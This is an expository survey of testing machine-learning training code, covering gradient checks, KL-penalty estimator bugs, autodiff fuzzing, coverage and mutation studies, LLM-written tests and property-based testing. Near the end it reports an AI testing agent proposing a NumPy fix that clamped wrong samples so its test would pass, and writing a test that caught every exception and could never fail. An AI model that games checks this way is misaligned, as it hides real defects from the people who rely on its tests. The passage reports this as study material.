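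When code samples randomly, each evaluation in a gradient check must use the same random numbers, or the difference between two draws will swamp the result. For example, a difference of 0.01 divided by 2 × 10⁻⁶ is 5,000. But fixing the random numbers can hide a wrong gradient. Suppose a model picks token A with probability p = 0.8 and token B otherwise, and gets a reward of 1 only for A. The expected reward is p, so its derivative with respect to p is 1. With the random draw fixed, changing p by a millionth almost never changes the token, so the central difference is almost always 0. Automatic differentiation can't differentiate through the choice of token, so it also gives 0, and the check passes even though both gradients are wrong.

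Policy-gradient methods, which are standard in reinforcement learning, differentiate a surrogate loss, which is the reward multiplied by log π(y), where π(y) is the probability of the sampled output y. The surrogate's value has no particular meaning, but its derivative, averaged over many samples, equals the derivative of the expected reward. A gradient check tests one sample at a time, so it can't verify that the average is right.

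Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found mistakes of this kind in published training code. Many training runs penalize the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from a reference model and is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the model's own samples. A natural way to code the penalty is to compute that logarithm for each sample and differentiate it, but this derivative omits the effect of the model's weights on which samples it draws. Tang and Munos give a surrogate that includes this effect, which is log π(y) multiplied by a stop-gradient of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

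Suppose the reference model in the two-token example gives each token a probability of 0.5. The true derivative of the KL divergence with respect to p is then log 4, or 1.39.

| Code for the penalty | Derivative if A is drawn | Derivative if B is drawn | Average | Gradient check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiate the logarithm | 1.25 | −5 | 0 | passes |
| Surrogate with stop-gradient | 0.59 | 4.58 | 1.39 | fails |

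The faulty code passes because 1.25 is the derivative of log(p/0.5) at p = 0.8, even though on average the faulty code applies no penalty and only adds noise. The correct code fails because the central difference also changes the factor behind the stop-gradient, so it gives 0.31 for token A, while automatic differentiation gives 0.59. The correct code passes only if the tester supplies that factor as a fixed number.

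A better test for this kind of code averages the gradient over many samples on a problem small enough to solve exactly. Tang and Munos used a problem with 100 possible outputs, so they could sum over all of them. The equation Certigrad's developers proved is about the same kind of average.

Tang and Munos say that the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct, and the pseudocode for the popular algorithm GRPO, differentiate a KL estimate directly. GRPO's estimate varies less between samples. Following its derivative does move the model towards the reference, but it minimises the KL divergence with the two models swapped. This made little difference when Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a reward, because the model stayed close to its reference. They also trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model. Those two models started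 much further apart, and the swapped version made little progress.

The practical damage from a wrong gradient varies. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of adding the penalty while training language models on mathematics problems. Putting the plain logarithm in the reward gives the right gradient, and training was stable. Putting it in the loss made training unstable. The lower-variance estimate gives a wrong gradient in both places, but training collapsed when it was in the reward and stayed stable when it was in the loss, as in GRPO. Even so, the configuration with the right gradient produced better models, both on mathematics and on science questions unlike the training problems.

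### Code that the check never runs

Large models mostly train in 16-bit arithmetic, often with kernels written for it. A gradient check in 64-bit arithmetic runs different code than training does, or the same code with different rounding. Testers can't just run the check in BF16, because even with the best step, the estimate could be wrong by 4%, as the table of errors shows.

*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces a training failure to this kind of rounding in flash attention, a memory-saving way to compute attention. BF16 keeps only seven bits of a number's fraction, so the computer rounds after each addition. Rounding errors usually go both ways and largely cancel. In this calculation, the errors in one direction were larger, so they built up over many additions and eventually made training unstable. A gradient check in 64-bit arithmetic would pass because the errors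 would be far too small to matter.

A gradient check on one GPU can also miss bugs in distributed training. One bug multiplied some of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's gradients by eight, but only when eight GPUs shared the work, so a one-GPU check wouldn't have run the faulty step.

### Searching for wrong derivatives in the libraries

Researchers mostly trust the derivatives their libraries compute. To test how far that trust is justified, Yang and colleagues used ∇Fuzz, a fuzzer (a program that generates many inputs to look for bugs). They ran it on PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and OneFlow, with 1,000 inputs for each function.

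For each input, ∇Fuzz first runs the function ten times to see whether its output is deterministic. It then runs the function with reverse-mode and forward-mode differentiation and checks that the outputs still agree. Next it compares the gradients from both modes with a numerical estimate computed from 64-bit inputs. If everything matches, it repeats the process on the gradient to test second derivatives.

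The fuzzer found 173 bugs. Developers confirmed 144 of them, including 117 that were previously unknown, and rejected 6. They had not yet responded about the rest. Of the confirmed bugs, 107 were in automatic differentiation: 46 only in reverse mode, 14 only in forward mode and 47 in both. Another four were in the libraries' own tools for numerical gradients, including tools related to gradcheck.

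Comparing the two modes can't reveal a bug if both return the same wrong number, so those cases need the numerical estimate. PyTorch's hardshrink function sets small values to zero and leaves the others unchanged. With its threshold at zero, it should return every input unchanged, with a derivative of 1. At an input of 0, both modes returned a derivative of 0, and only the numerical estimate was right. A related function, rrelu, returned zero gradients where the numerical estimate was 1. PyTorch's developers called that a massive bug and fixed it immediately.

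The numerical estimate also caused false alarms. Before filtering, 66.7% of the gradient mismatches were not bugs. Yang and colleagues discarded cases where the output or numerical gradient changed between the input and five random neighbours, which suggests a corner, and cases where the function changed the precision of its input. This cut the share to 22.4% without discarding any real bugs. Sampling neighbours ten times further away would have discarded two real bugs in PyTorch.

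Developers sometimes disagreed about what counts as a bug. At x = −0.125 in BF16, JAX's sinc function, sin(πx)/(πx), had a derivative of 0.344 in reverse mode and 0.375 in forward mode. The true value is 0.405, so the reverse-mode result was 15% too low. The developers rejected the report because they consider such errors worth accepting for speed.

These counts can't be used to calculate a detection rate, since nobody knows how many bugs the libraries contained. The tests executed only 25.8% of the lines in PyTorch's C++ code, so there were probably more bugs to find.

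Newer fuzzers use other sources of correct answers. *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (2026) compares functions across frameworks. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on silent library bugs, turn known bugs into tests for similar functions. One known bug involved PyTorch's argmax, which returns the position of the largest value and has no gradient by design. The similar function amax returns the value itself and does have a gradient, so a test copied from argmax reported correct behaviour as a bug. Their validation step rejected the report.

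## Experiments on whether coverage predicts fault detection

A test can't detect a fault in code it never executes, so suites with higher coverage ought to find more faults. Experiments on ordinary software mostly confirm this, but researchers disagree about the reason. Larger suites usually have higher coverage, and they might find more faults simply because they contain more tests. Two papers at the same conference in 2014 reached nearly opposite conclusions, and researchers from both later worked together to explain the difference.

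### Mutation testing

A researcher needs a program with known faults to measure how well a test suite finds them. Collections of real bugs are small, so most experiments use mutation testing. A tool makes thousands of copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different constant, a reversed condition or a missing function call. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite detects, or "kills".

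Some mutants can't be killed because they behave exactly like the original program. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of a loop that counts up from zero and stops when `index == 10`. Changing the condition to `index >= 10` makes no difference because the loop stops at 10 either way. Researchers try to leave such equivalent mutants out of the score, but no algorithm can identify all of them, and checking thousands by hand takes too long.

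Inozemtseva and Holmes counted a mutant as equivalent if the project's complete test suite failed to kill it. This rule also discards mutants that the developers never tested for. In Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it removed 35% of the mutants. The complete suite executed only 67% of POI's statements, so many of the discarded mutants were probably in code that no test ran.

### Comparing suites of the same size

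Inozemtseva and Holmes used five large Java programs and their developers' tests. They drew random suites of 3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on from each program's tests, 1,000 of each size and 31,000 in total. For every suite, they measured statement coverage (essentially line coverage), decision coverage (another name for branch coverage) and modified condition coverage (a stricter relative of MC/DC).

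They also scored each suite in two ways, because a mutation score combines two quantities:

share of mutants killed = share in executed code × share of those that the tests kill

Suppose suite A executes the code containing 50% of the mutants and kills 80% of those, while suite B executes the code containing 60% and kills 70% of those. B has the higher overall score, 42% of all mutants against 40%, although A tests the code it reaches more thoroughly. Coverage closely tracks the share of mutants in executed code, so some correlation with the overall score is almost automatic. A more demanding experiment checks whether coverage also predicts the share of reached mutants that the tests kill.

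The table gives the correlations with statement coverage when suites of all sizes are compared together. Kendall's τ measures how often two rankings agree. It is 1 if the suite with higher coverage always has the higher score, and 0 if the two are unrelated. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.8 means the rankings agree on 90% of pairs.

| Program | Lines of Java | Coverage of complete suite | τ with share of all mutants killed | τ with share of reached mutants killed |
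|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 283,845 | 67% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 724,089 | 76% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 178,018 | 27% | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 125,659 | 54% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 80,462 | 91% | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Most of these correlations are high, but they come from comparing suites of 3 tests with suites of 1,000. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of equal size, every correlation fell. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, the correlation dropped to about zero for both scores. For Apache POI, the correlation with the overall score fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the suite size and the kind of coverage, which is still high enough to be useful. In general, coverage correlated moderately with the overall score and weakly with the share of reached mutants killed.

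Stricter kinds of coverage did not predict fault detection any better. Statement, decision and modified condition coverage ranked the suites almost identically, with τ between 0.91 and 0.92. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that aviation's MC/DC requirement may raise costs without necessarily raising quality. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence, since few of their random suites came close to full coverage, and some earlier studies had found that coverage matters only at very high levels.

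### Judging one suite by itself

Developers usually have one test suite and want to know whether it is good enough; they rarely choose between a thousand random ones. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, therefore compared different projects. They began with 1,254 Java projects from GitHub, of which only 729 had any tests. Many of those failed to build, had failing tests or timed out, and the final comparison of statement coverage with mutation score included 232 projects.

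Statement coverage predicted the mutation score better than branch coverage, path coverage or block coverage (the share of unbroken runs of statements that the tests execute). In the table, R² is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. Randoop is a tool that generates random tests.

| Coverage | R², developers' tests | τ, developers' tests | R², Randoop's tests | τ, Randoop's tests |
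|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Block | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Branch | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Path | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Gopinath and colleagues attribute the advantage of statement coverage to differences in how many mutants each piece of code contains. If one side of an if-statement has ten lines and the other has one, testing either side gives 50% branch coverage, but the longer side contains more mutants and probably more real mistakes.

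The R² of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks because Gopinath and colleagues forced the regression line through zero, reasoning that a suite that executes no code kills no mutants. Statistical software usually calculates R² for such a line by comparing it with a prediction of zero for every project, which is easy to beat. The rank correlation of 0.82 doesn't have this problem, but the wide range of coverage raises it. Some projects had almost no coverage and others had nearly full coverage, so their mutation scores were bound to differ. Among the 41 projects with at least 80% statement coverage, τ was only 0.46, so coverage was much better at distinguishing poorly tested projects from well-tested ones than at ranking the well-tested ones.

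### Whether to hold suite size fixed

Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) tried to settle the disagreement in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*. They argue that researchers shouldn't hold suite size fixed, because developers don't set out to write a fixed number of tests. A developer who notices untested code writes a test for it, which increases the coverage, the size of the suite and its chance of finding a fault. Comparing only suites of equal size removes part of the benefit the experiment is meant to measure. The number of tests is also somewhat arbitrary, since a programmer can put ten checks in one test or spread them across ten.

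Chen and colleagues also found a statistical problem in experiments on real bugs. A suite either detects a particular bug or doesn't, and a yes-or-no result can't be perfectly correlated with a score that varies continuously. If a share p of the suites detect the bug and the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites detect the bug, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do.

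For example, the program Closure had 6,068 tests, 23 of which detected a particular bug. A random suite containing a tenth of the tests has about a 90% chance of leaving out each of the 23, so it misses all of them with probability 0.9²³, or about 9%. The other 91% of suites detect the bug, so the highest possible correlation is 0.56, which a researcher could easily mistake for a mediocre relationship. Chen and colleagues use this limit to explain why an earlier study by Papadakis and colleagues found that mutation scores barely predicted the detection of real bugs once suite size was fixed.

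This limit doesn't undermine the results of Inozemtseva and Holmes, who counted how many mutants each suite killed rather than recording a yes-or-no outcome. Their finding for Joda Time still holds for random suites, but it is open to the objection that developers don't write random suites.

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment with 231 real Java bugs and the developers' tests. They went through the tests in random order, kept each one that increased coverage, and recorded whether the growing suite detected the bug. They repeated this 100 times for each bug and compared the results with random suites of the same size. Until no test could add coverage, choosing tests by coverage worked better than choosing at random and at least as well as choosing them by the mutants they killed. After that, choosing tests that killed additional mutants worked best. This is fairly good evidence that coverage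 helps in choosing tests, and the number of tests can't explain the result because the random suites were equally large.

### Tests written by language models

Language models can write many test suites for the same code, which gives researchers a new way to study whether coverage predicts fault detection. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, collected 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. The models wrote one set of tests from the corrected code and another from the buggy code.

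When the models wrote tests from correct code, coverage was a meaningful indicator of which models wrote better tests for catching later mistakes. Suite size made little difference to this result. Coverage did not reliably indicate whether tests would expose a bug when the models had seen only the buggy code. This is probably because a model sometimes assumes the code's behaviour is correct and writes a test that expects the wrong answer, which adds as much coverage as a test that expects the right one.

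Mutation testing doesn't help in that situation because it starts from a suite that passes on the unmodified code. Zhao and colleagues would have had to discard the failing tests, which had found the bug. A researcher who asks an AI to test a new training script is usually in the same position, because nobody knows yet whether the script is correct.

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared tests written by the model Gemini 2.5 Flash with the projects' existing human tests on 29 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A bug counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one. The model's tests detected 20 of the bugs (69%), while the human tests detected 5 (17.2%). Coverage was much closer. The model's tests executed 88.5% of lines and 82.1% of branches, and the human tests executed 84.8% and 75.2%.

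The AI's prompt could include a description of the problem and the patch that fixed it, whereas the developers had written their tests before the bug was known or without reference to it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the AI is a better tester, but it does suggest that knowing what to look for can matter far more than executing a few extra lines. This evidence is indirect, because the coverage figures are averages over 52 tasks, 23 of which weren't among the 29 bugs.

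An example from the video downloader youtube-dl shows how the gap can arise. A function converts subtitle times such as "7s" into numbers using a regular expression (a pattern for matching text). The human test tried several valid times, an empty string and "abc". The AI also tried ".5s", which the pattern didn't handle. The pattern takes up one line of code, so a coverage tool doesn't show whether a test has tried a time that starts with a decimal point. It has the same limitation for vectorised code.

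Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, looked for other cases that AI-written tests tend to miss. Four models wrote 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions. About a fifth failed to compile or run successfully, and 15.6% of those failures involved an incorrect assertion. Such a test can still add to coverage, since it executes the code before it fails. The tests that ran properly covered over 93% of the relevant true-or-false inputs, but only 34.8% of the missing values, 38.8% of the empty inputs and 23.8% of the negative numbers. They hardly checked error handling, scoring 0.10 out of 1 for the code that runs after an error. In a data loader, that code might catch a reading error and quietly skip the record.

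### Generated tests for PyTorch and TensorFlow

Automatic test generators have trouble reaching much of the code in machine learning libraries. *Constraint-Guided Unit Test Generation for Machine Learning Libraries* (Krodinger, Hajdari and colleagues, 2025) tested 165 Python modules from PyTorch and TensorFlow. Pynguin, a standard generator, reached an average branch coverage of 36.1% on PyTorch and 30.8% on TensorFlow.

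Much of the difficulty comes from the inputs. Many library functions accept only tensors (arrays of numbers) with a certain shape and number type. Pynguin doesn't know these rules, so it may call a function with no tensor at all, and the function stops before doing any real work. Krodinger and colleagues built PynguinML, which takes the rules from the libraries' documentation and usually generates suitable tensors. It still sends some invalid inputs on purpose, to test the code that rejects them. Branch coverage rose to 40.8% on PyTorch and 36.3% on TensorFlow, a gain of about five percentage points. (The paper also advertises coverage "up to 63.9%" higher, but that number is a score on a scale from the worst run to the best.)

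More than half of the branches therefore remained untested. Some modules are very large, and the search was still finding new branches when it reached its 15-minute limit. The coverage figures are also weak evidence of correctness, because Pynguin builds its tests to pass on the current code. If a call raises an exception, the generated test expects that exception. Silent bugs raise no exceptions, so the tests would pass despite them.

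### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a measure called neuron coverage for testing trained networks. A neuron is a small unit in a network that combines its inputs into one number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

NC = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for some test input x) / (total number of neurons)

Here out(n, x) is neuron n's output for input x, scaled between 0 and 1 within its layer. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. Four have outputs above 0, so coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0. Only one has an output above 0.75, so raising the threshold to 0.75 cuts coverage to 17%.

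A tester learns little about a trained network from line coverage, because almost any input runs the same code. Neuron coverage varies more. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. But neuron coverage measures how the inputs exercise a particular set of trained weights, so it isn't evidence that the code that produced those weights is correct. The masked loss that divides by the wrong number contains no neurons, so neuron coverage can't detect the error.

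Neuron coverage hasn't worked very well for testing trained models either. Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 suites of images for eight models. They altered the images slightly to cause wrong predictions and, in many suites, to activate more neurons. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that caused wrong predictions, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less realistic.

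*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of the measure on language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, which suggests that the measures mostly respond to unfamiliar inputs. They were better at measuring variety, correctly reflecting how varied the inputs were in 26 of 33 configurations and how evenly the inputs were spread over categories in 30 of 33.

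### Finding untested code and setting a target

Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find poorly tested code but not as a quality target for test suites. The later work on suite size doesn't really change that advice. Chen and colleagues showed that coverage is a good guide to which test to add next. But when they took suites that detected a real bug and removed tests that could go without reducing coverage, the smaller suites were substantially worse at detecting the bug. Tests that look redundant in a coverage report can therefore be the ones that catch a bug. When they instead kept enough tests to kill the same mutants, most suites detected the bug as well as before.

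Tests can meet a fixed coverage target by executing code without checking the results. Some suites in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reached 100% coverage but detected only 4% of the mutants.

The experiments that compared test suites mainly used Java programs with many ordinary branches to cover. Vectorised training code has far fewer branches, so coverage probably stops being useful much sooner, sometimes after a single test. Chen and colleagues' results support starting to use mutants at that point.

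Mutation testing can be slow. Joda Time, the smallest of the five programs that Inozemtseva and Holmes studied, had 9,552 mutants. Running a full ten-second test suite on each one would take more than a day. A research group could reasonably limit the mutants to short pieces of code where a silent bug would do the most damage, such as the loss, the mask and the grader, and test that code on small inputs with known answers.

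## Experiments with property-based tests

A researcher can work out the correct loss for four numbers by hand, but doing so for a thousand batches would take far too long. A property-based test needs only a rule that every correct output must satisfy, so a computer can generate inputs and check the outputs for as long as time allows.

### Finding a counterexample and shrinking it

Haskell programmers have had a tool for property-based testing, QuickCheck, since about 2000. The most widely used one today is Hypothesis, for Python. The tester describes the valid inputs and writes the property as ordinary test code. Hypothesis then generates inputs to find a counterexample, an input that violates the property. By default it stops after 100 inputs, or earlier if it finds a counterexample or runs out of new inputs.

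The first counterexample Hypothesis finds is often long and messy, so Hypothesis shrinks it by trying simpler inputs and keeping those that still fail. *Property-based testing in Python* (de Oliveira, Corgozinho et al., 2026) gives the example of an addition function that wrongly subtracts when its first number exceeds 10,000. The property is that add(x, y) equals add(y, x), and Hypothesis reports a failure at x = 10001 and y = 1. At x = 10000 the bug disappears, and at y = 0 adding and subtracting give the same result. The programmer can therefore find the faulty condition almost directly from the reported numbers.

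A function that multiplied its inputs would pass a test that add(x, y) equals add(y, x), since x × y also equals y × x. Testing a second property, that add(x, 0) equals x, would catch the error.

### Four kinds of property for scientific code

*Falsify your Software* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2020) describes four kinds of property that suit most scientific programs. The simplest is a limit on the output. The softmax function turns a list of numbers into probabilities, so its outputs must sum to 1. A naive version computes e^x for each number and divides by the total. It works on small numbers, but Hypothesis quickly finds that it fails on the single input 710, because e^710 is too large for a 64-bit floating-point number. Subtracting the largest input from every input before taking exponentials fixes this.

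A round-trip property holds if undoing an operation returns the original, as when a program saves data and loads it back unchanged. Hatfield-Dodds once spent almost a month looking for the cause of corruption in multi-gigabyte data files. Within a few hours of starting on a round-trip test, he found that the code mishandled spaces in the file header.

Differential tests can also use generated inputs. NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, has a function called einsum with an optional faster method. That method checked whether an array contained the number 1 instead of whether it had a side of length 1. NumPy's own test missed the bug because it compared the two methods on arrays full of ones, one of which had a side of length 1. The developer of another library found the bug with property-based tests that varied both the shapes and the contents of the arrays.

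The fourth kind is a metamorphic relation, which compares the outputs for two related inputs. For example, a tester can check that sin(π − x) equals sin(x) without knowing either value. Such checks are especially useful in research, where running the new code may be the only way to get an answer.

Hatfield-Dodds gives an incorrect example of a metamorphic relation, saying that multiplying all of softmax's inputs by the same number should leave the output unchanged. The inputs 0 and 1 give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, but doubling the inputs gives 0.12 and 0.88. The correct rule is that *adding* the same number to every input leaves the output unchanged. A mistake like this is usually noticed quickly because correct code fails the test. A rule that is true but too weak is harder to notice because faulty code passes.

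### Testing advantages in reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning method GRPO has a short calculation that shows how easily this can happen. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a grader gives each answer a reward r. The code then computes an advantage for each answer from the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards:

A = (r − mean) / std

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. For the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1, 1.

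The table shows how two faulty versions do on tests of six properties. One version computes mean − r, which reverses every sign and trains the model towards worse answers. The other takes the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch instead of over each group. All the tests except the last use a batch with only one group.

| Property | Sign reversed | Whole-batch version |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages sum to zero | pass | pass |
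| Reordering the rewards reorders the advantages to match | pass | pass |
| Adding the same number to every reward changes nothing | pass | pass |
| Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes nothing | pass | pass |
| A higher reward gives a higher advantage | fail | pass |
| Changing another group's rewards leaves this group's advantages alone | pass | fail |

A tester could easily write the first four properties, watch them pass on hundreds of inputs and conclude that the code works. The property that catches the reversed sign looks almost too obvious to write down:

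```
@given(st.lists(st.integers(0, 10), min_size=2))
def test_higher_reward_gives_higher_advantage(rewards):
    a = advantages(rewards)
    for i in range(len(rewards)):
        for j in range(len(rewards)):
            if rewards[i] > rewards[j]:
                assert a[i] > a[j]
```

With the sign reversed, this fails for any two different rewards, and Hypothesis would probably shrink the failure to the list [0, 1].

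A test with one group can't catch the whole-batch version, because the group is the whole batch. A test with two groups can also miss it. If both have the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, the overall mean and standard deviation are 0.5, the same as each group's. Changing the second group's rewards to 1, 0, 0, 0 exposes the bug, because the first group's advantages change from 1, −1, −1, 1 to 1.29, −0.77, −0.77, 1.29. Checking that each group's advantages sum to zero would then catch it too, since the first group's sum is 1.03. Researchers can similarly change one input and check that an output stays the same to test whether a model lets examples in a batch affect each other, or whether a reward depends on a chain of thought that it should ignore.

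Even together, the six properties miss some mistakes. PyTorch's standard deviation function divides by n − 1 by default, while the formula above divides by n. With four rewards, using PyTorch's default makes every advantage about 13% smaller, and every test in the table still passes. Requiring the squared advantages to average 1 would reveal the difference, but the researcher has to decide which version is right.

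Correct code can also fail such a test. If all the rewards in a group are equal, their standard deviation is zero, so programmers usually add a small constant to it before dividing by it. With a constant of 0.0001, dividing the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 by 5,000 roughly halves their advantages, which breaks the rule about multiplication. The tester has to restrict the range of multipliers to avoid this. Without the constant, equal rewards would produce 0/0, which is recorded as NaN ("not a number"). The test above would still pass, because it makes no comparisons when all the rewards are equal.

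### Comparisons with hand-written examples

*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) used mutation testing on 40 projects. On average, each property-based test found about 50 times as many mutants as a unit test. Of the mutants that the property-based tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs.

These figures are per test, so they don't show that a suite of property tests finds more than a suite of examples. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) compared both individual tests and whole suites in four modules of a TypeScript program. The property tests killed 6 to 33 times as many mutants per test as the hand-written tests, but of 366 mutants, they killed only three that the hand-written tests had missed. Ravi and Coblenz found much less overlap between the two kinds of test, so the benefit of adding property tests probably depends a lot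 on how thorough the existing examples are.

Property tests can also depend too heavily on the code they test. If a test uses a faulty function to calculate the expected answer, the fault changes that answer too. Correcting this problem in one of the four modules raised the number of mutants killed from 12 to 21 with no additional tests.

The Python result may also not apply to silent bugs. The most effective property tests looked for exceptions, checked types or checked whether a collection contained an item. They found over 19 times as many mutants as other kinds of property test, but tests for exceptions and types would probably miss most silent bugs.

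Experiments in Java help explain why testing many inputs can be better than testing one. *Teralizer* (2025), which describes a tool for turning example tests into property tests, gives the example of a test that checks that the absolute-value function returns 0 for input 0. A mutant changes the condition x ≥ 0 to x = 0. The test still passes, but the function now returns a negative number for any positive input. A property test that also tries positive inputs kills the mutant without executing any new path in the original code.

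In *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (2026), the generated property tests reached almost the same mutants as two other sets of generated tests but killed a larger share of them. Because the properties came from the current code, these tests can catch only later changes.

### An AI agent that searches for bugs

Writing properties takes time and knowledge of the code, which is one reason developers use them less than example-based tests. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent, running Claude Opus 4.1, that does this work. The agent read a module's code and documentation, proposed properties and tested them with Hypothesis. If a test failed, it considered whether the code or the test was at fault before writing a report. It was instructed to test only behavior claimed in the code or its documentation.

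The agent examined 933 modules from 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports. After excluding the fifth of reports that an AI grader scored lowest, two of the researchers judged a random sample of 50 from the rest. They found that 56% described valid bugs and 32% were both valid and worth reporting to the developers. A new scoring system then gave 21 reports full marks, and 18 of those (86%) were valid. The two reviewers often disagreed at first, so the definition of a valid bug was somewhat uncertain. The experiment also can't show how many bugs the agent missed.

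The cost was about $10 per valid bug. One valid report concerned a function that should split a dictionary into chunks but returned the first chunk every time. The agent found the bug by testing whether joining the chunks gave back the original dictionary. In a data loader, the same mistake would train a model repeatedly on the first batch, and the loss would still fall.

The agent also found a bug in NumPy's `random.wald`, which draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. These numbers must be positive, but with a mean of 100 million the function sometimes returned negative ones. The cause was catastrophic cancellation, in which subtracting two nearly equal numbers leaves mostly rounding error. For instance, 64-bit floating-point arithmetic calculates (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ as 0, because it rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 to 10¹⁶.

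Anthropic's *Property-Based Testing* reproduces a transcript of the agent's run on this function. The agent suggested replacing any zero or negative result with the smallest positive number. Every sample would then be positive, so the test would pass, but the replaced samples would still be wrong. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues say in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that this fix was incorrect. They rewrote the calculation to avoid the cancellation, which made its relative error nearly ten orders of magnitude smaller, and NumPy accepted the change.

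The agent's properties were sometimes wrong. It reported that a date library's Easter function returned a Friday for the year 2480. The developers replied that the function was meant to return a date in the older Julian calendar. The agent had checked that date against the modern calendar.

The test in that report was also flawed. It caught every exception, including the one that a failed assertion raises, so it could never fail. In another run, the agent noticed that it had made the same mistake, removed the exception handling and found a real bug. A researcher who asks an AI to write tests could check for this mistake by planting an obvious bug and confirming that a test fails.

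### Numerical bugs in machine learning programs

Some numerical bugs appear only at extreme values that random inputs seldom reach. In *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions*, Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues (2025) listed 61 functions with this problem and designed six kinds of test oracle for them. The simplest check for infinity, NaN or a value outside the function's known range. The others compare the output with the result from a rewritten formula, a more stable algorithm, another library or the same calculation in higher precision.

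Repeating a calculation at higher precision can reveal large errors. The remainder when 1,933,053,808 is divided by 53 is 19, but a 32-bit floating-point calculation gives 35. The 32-bit format can't store the first number exactly, so the computer uses one that is 16 larger.

The researchers also built a fuzzer that searches for inputs that trigger these failures. For 25 of the functions, they trained a small classifier to predict, from the values reaching the function, whether larger or smaller ones would make it fail. The fuzzer uses automatic differentiation to find how to change the program's input to move those values in the predicted direction, and repeats this until an oracle confirms a failure or time runs out.

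| Tool | Known bugs found, out of 79 | New bugs found in 15 GitHub programs |
|---|---|---|
| Sharmin and colleagues' fuzzer | 79 | 13 |
| RANUM, a specialised tool for numerical bugs | 79 | 3 |
| Hypothesis | 23 | 3 |

Hypothesis ran with its default settings for up to 30 minutes per program. Of the 92 bugs the fuzzer found, 88 produced infinity or NaN, so the property that every output is finite would have been enough to recognise them. Hypothesis missed most of them because it didn't generate inputs that triggered them.

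The other four bugs were harder to recognise. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It divides by the length of each vector, and PyTorch replaces any length below 10⁻⁸ with 10⁻⁸, presumably to avoid dividing by zero. In one example the true length was 9.2 × 10⁻⁹, so PyTorch returned 0.84 when the right answer was 0.91. Both values are between −1 and 1, as a cosine similarity should be, so only a comparison with a more accurate calculation revealed the error.

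Developers had confirmed only one of the 13 new bugs, and one of the others is debatable. A model for detecting tumours in brain scans gave some images with tumours a probability just under 0.5, which counted as "no tumour". Sharmin and colleagues blamed the weight initialisation method, and the model classified the images correctly with a different one. But the faulty probabilities were all around 0.499, which suggests that the model had learned almost nothing from the images. This failure looks more like unsuccessful training than a numerical error on particular inputs.

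### What property-based tests miss

A property test can detect a bug only if somebody has written a property that the bug violates. de Oliveira and colleagues classified 367 tests from Python projects and found that 30% compared the output with a trusted result. Only 4% checked that outputs stayed within limits, although such tests are among the easiest to write. None checked that applying an operation twice gave the same result as applying it once, as should be true of code that removes duplicate records.

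The generator may also never produce an input that triggers the bug. Hypothesis' *Strategies Reference* says that its array strategies generate shapes with at most three dimensions by default, and no side longer than six. GPU kernels often process data in blocks of, say, 128 numbers, so arrays this small would never expose a bug at the boundary between two blocks. A tester can ask for larger arrays, but Hypothesis will often fill most of a large array with one repeated value to save time, so a bug that swaps two elements may not change the output.

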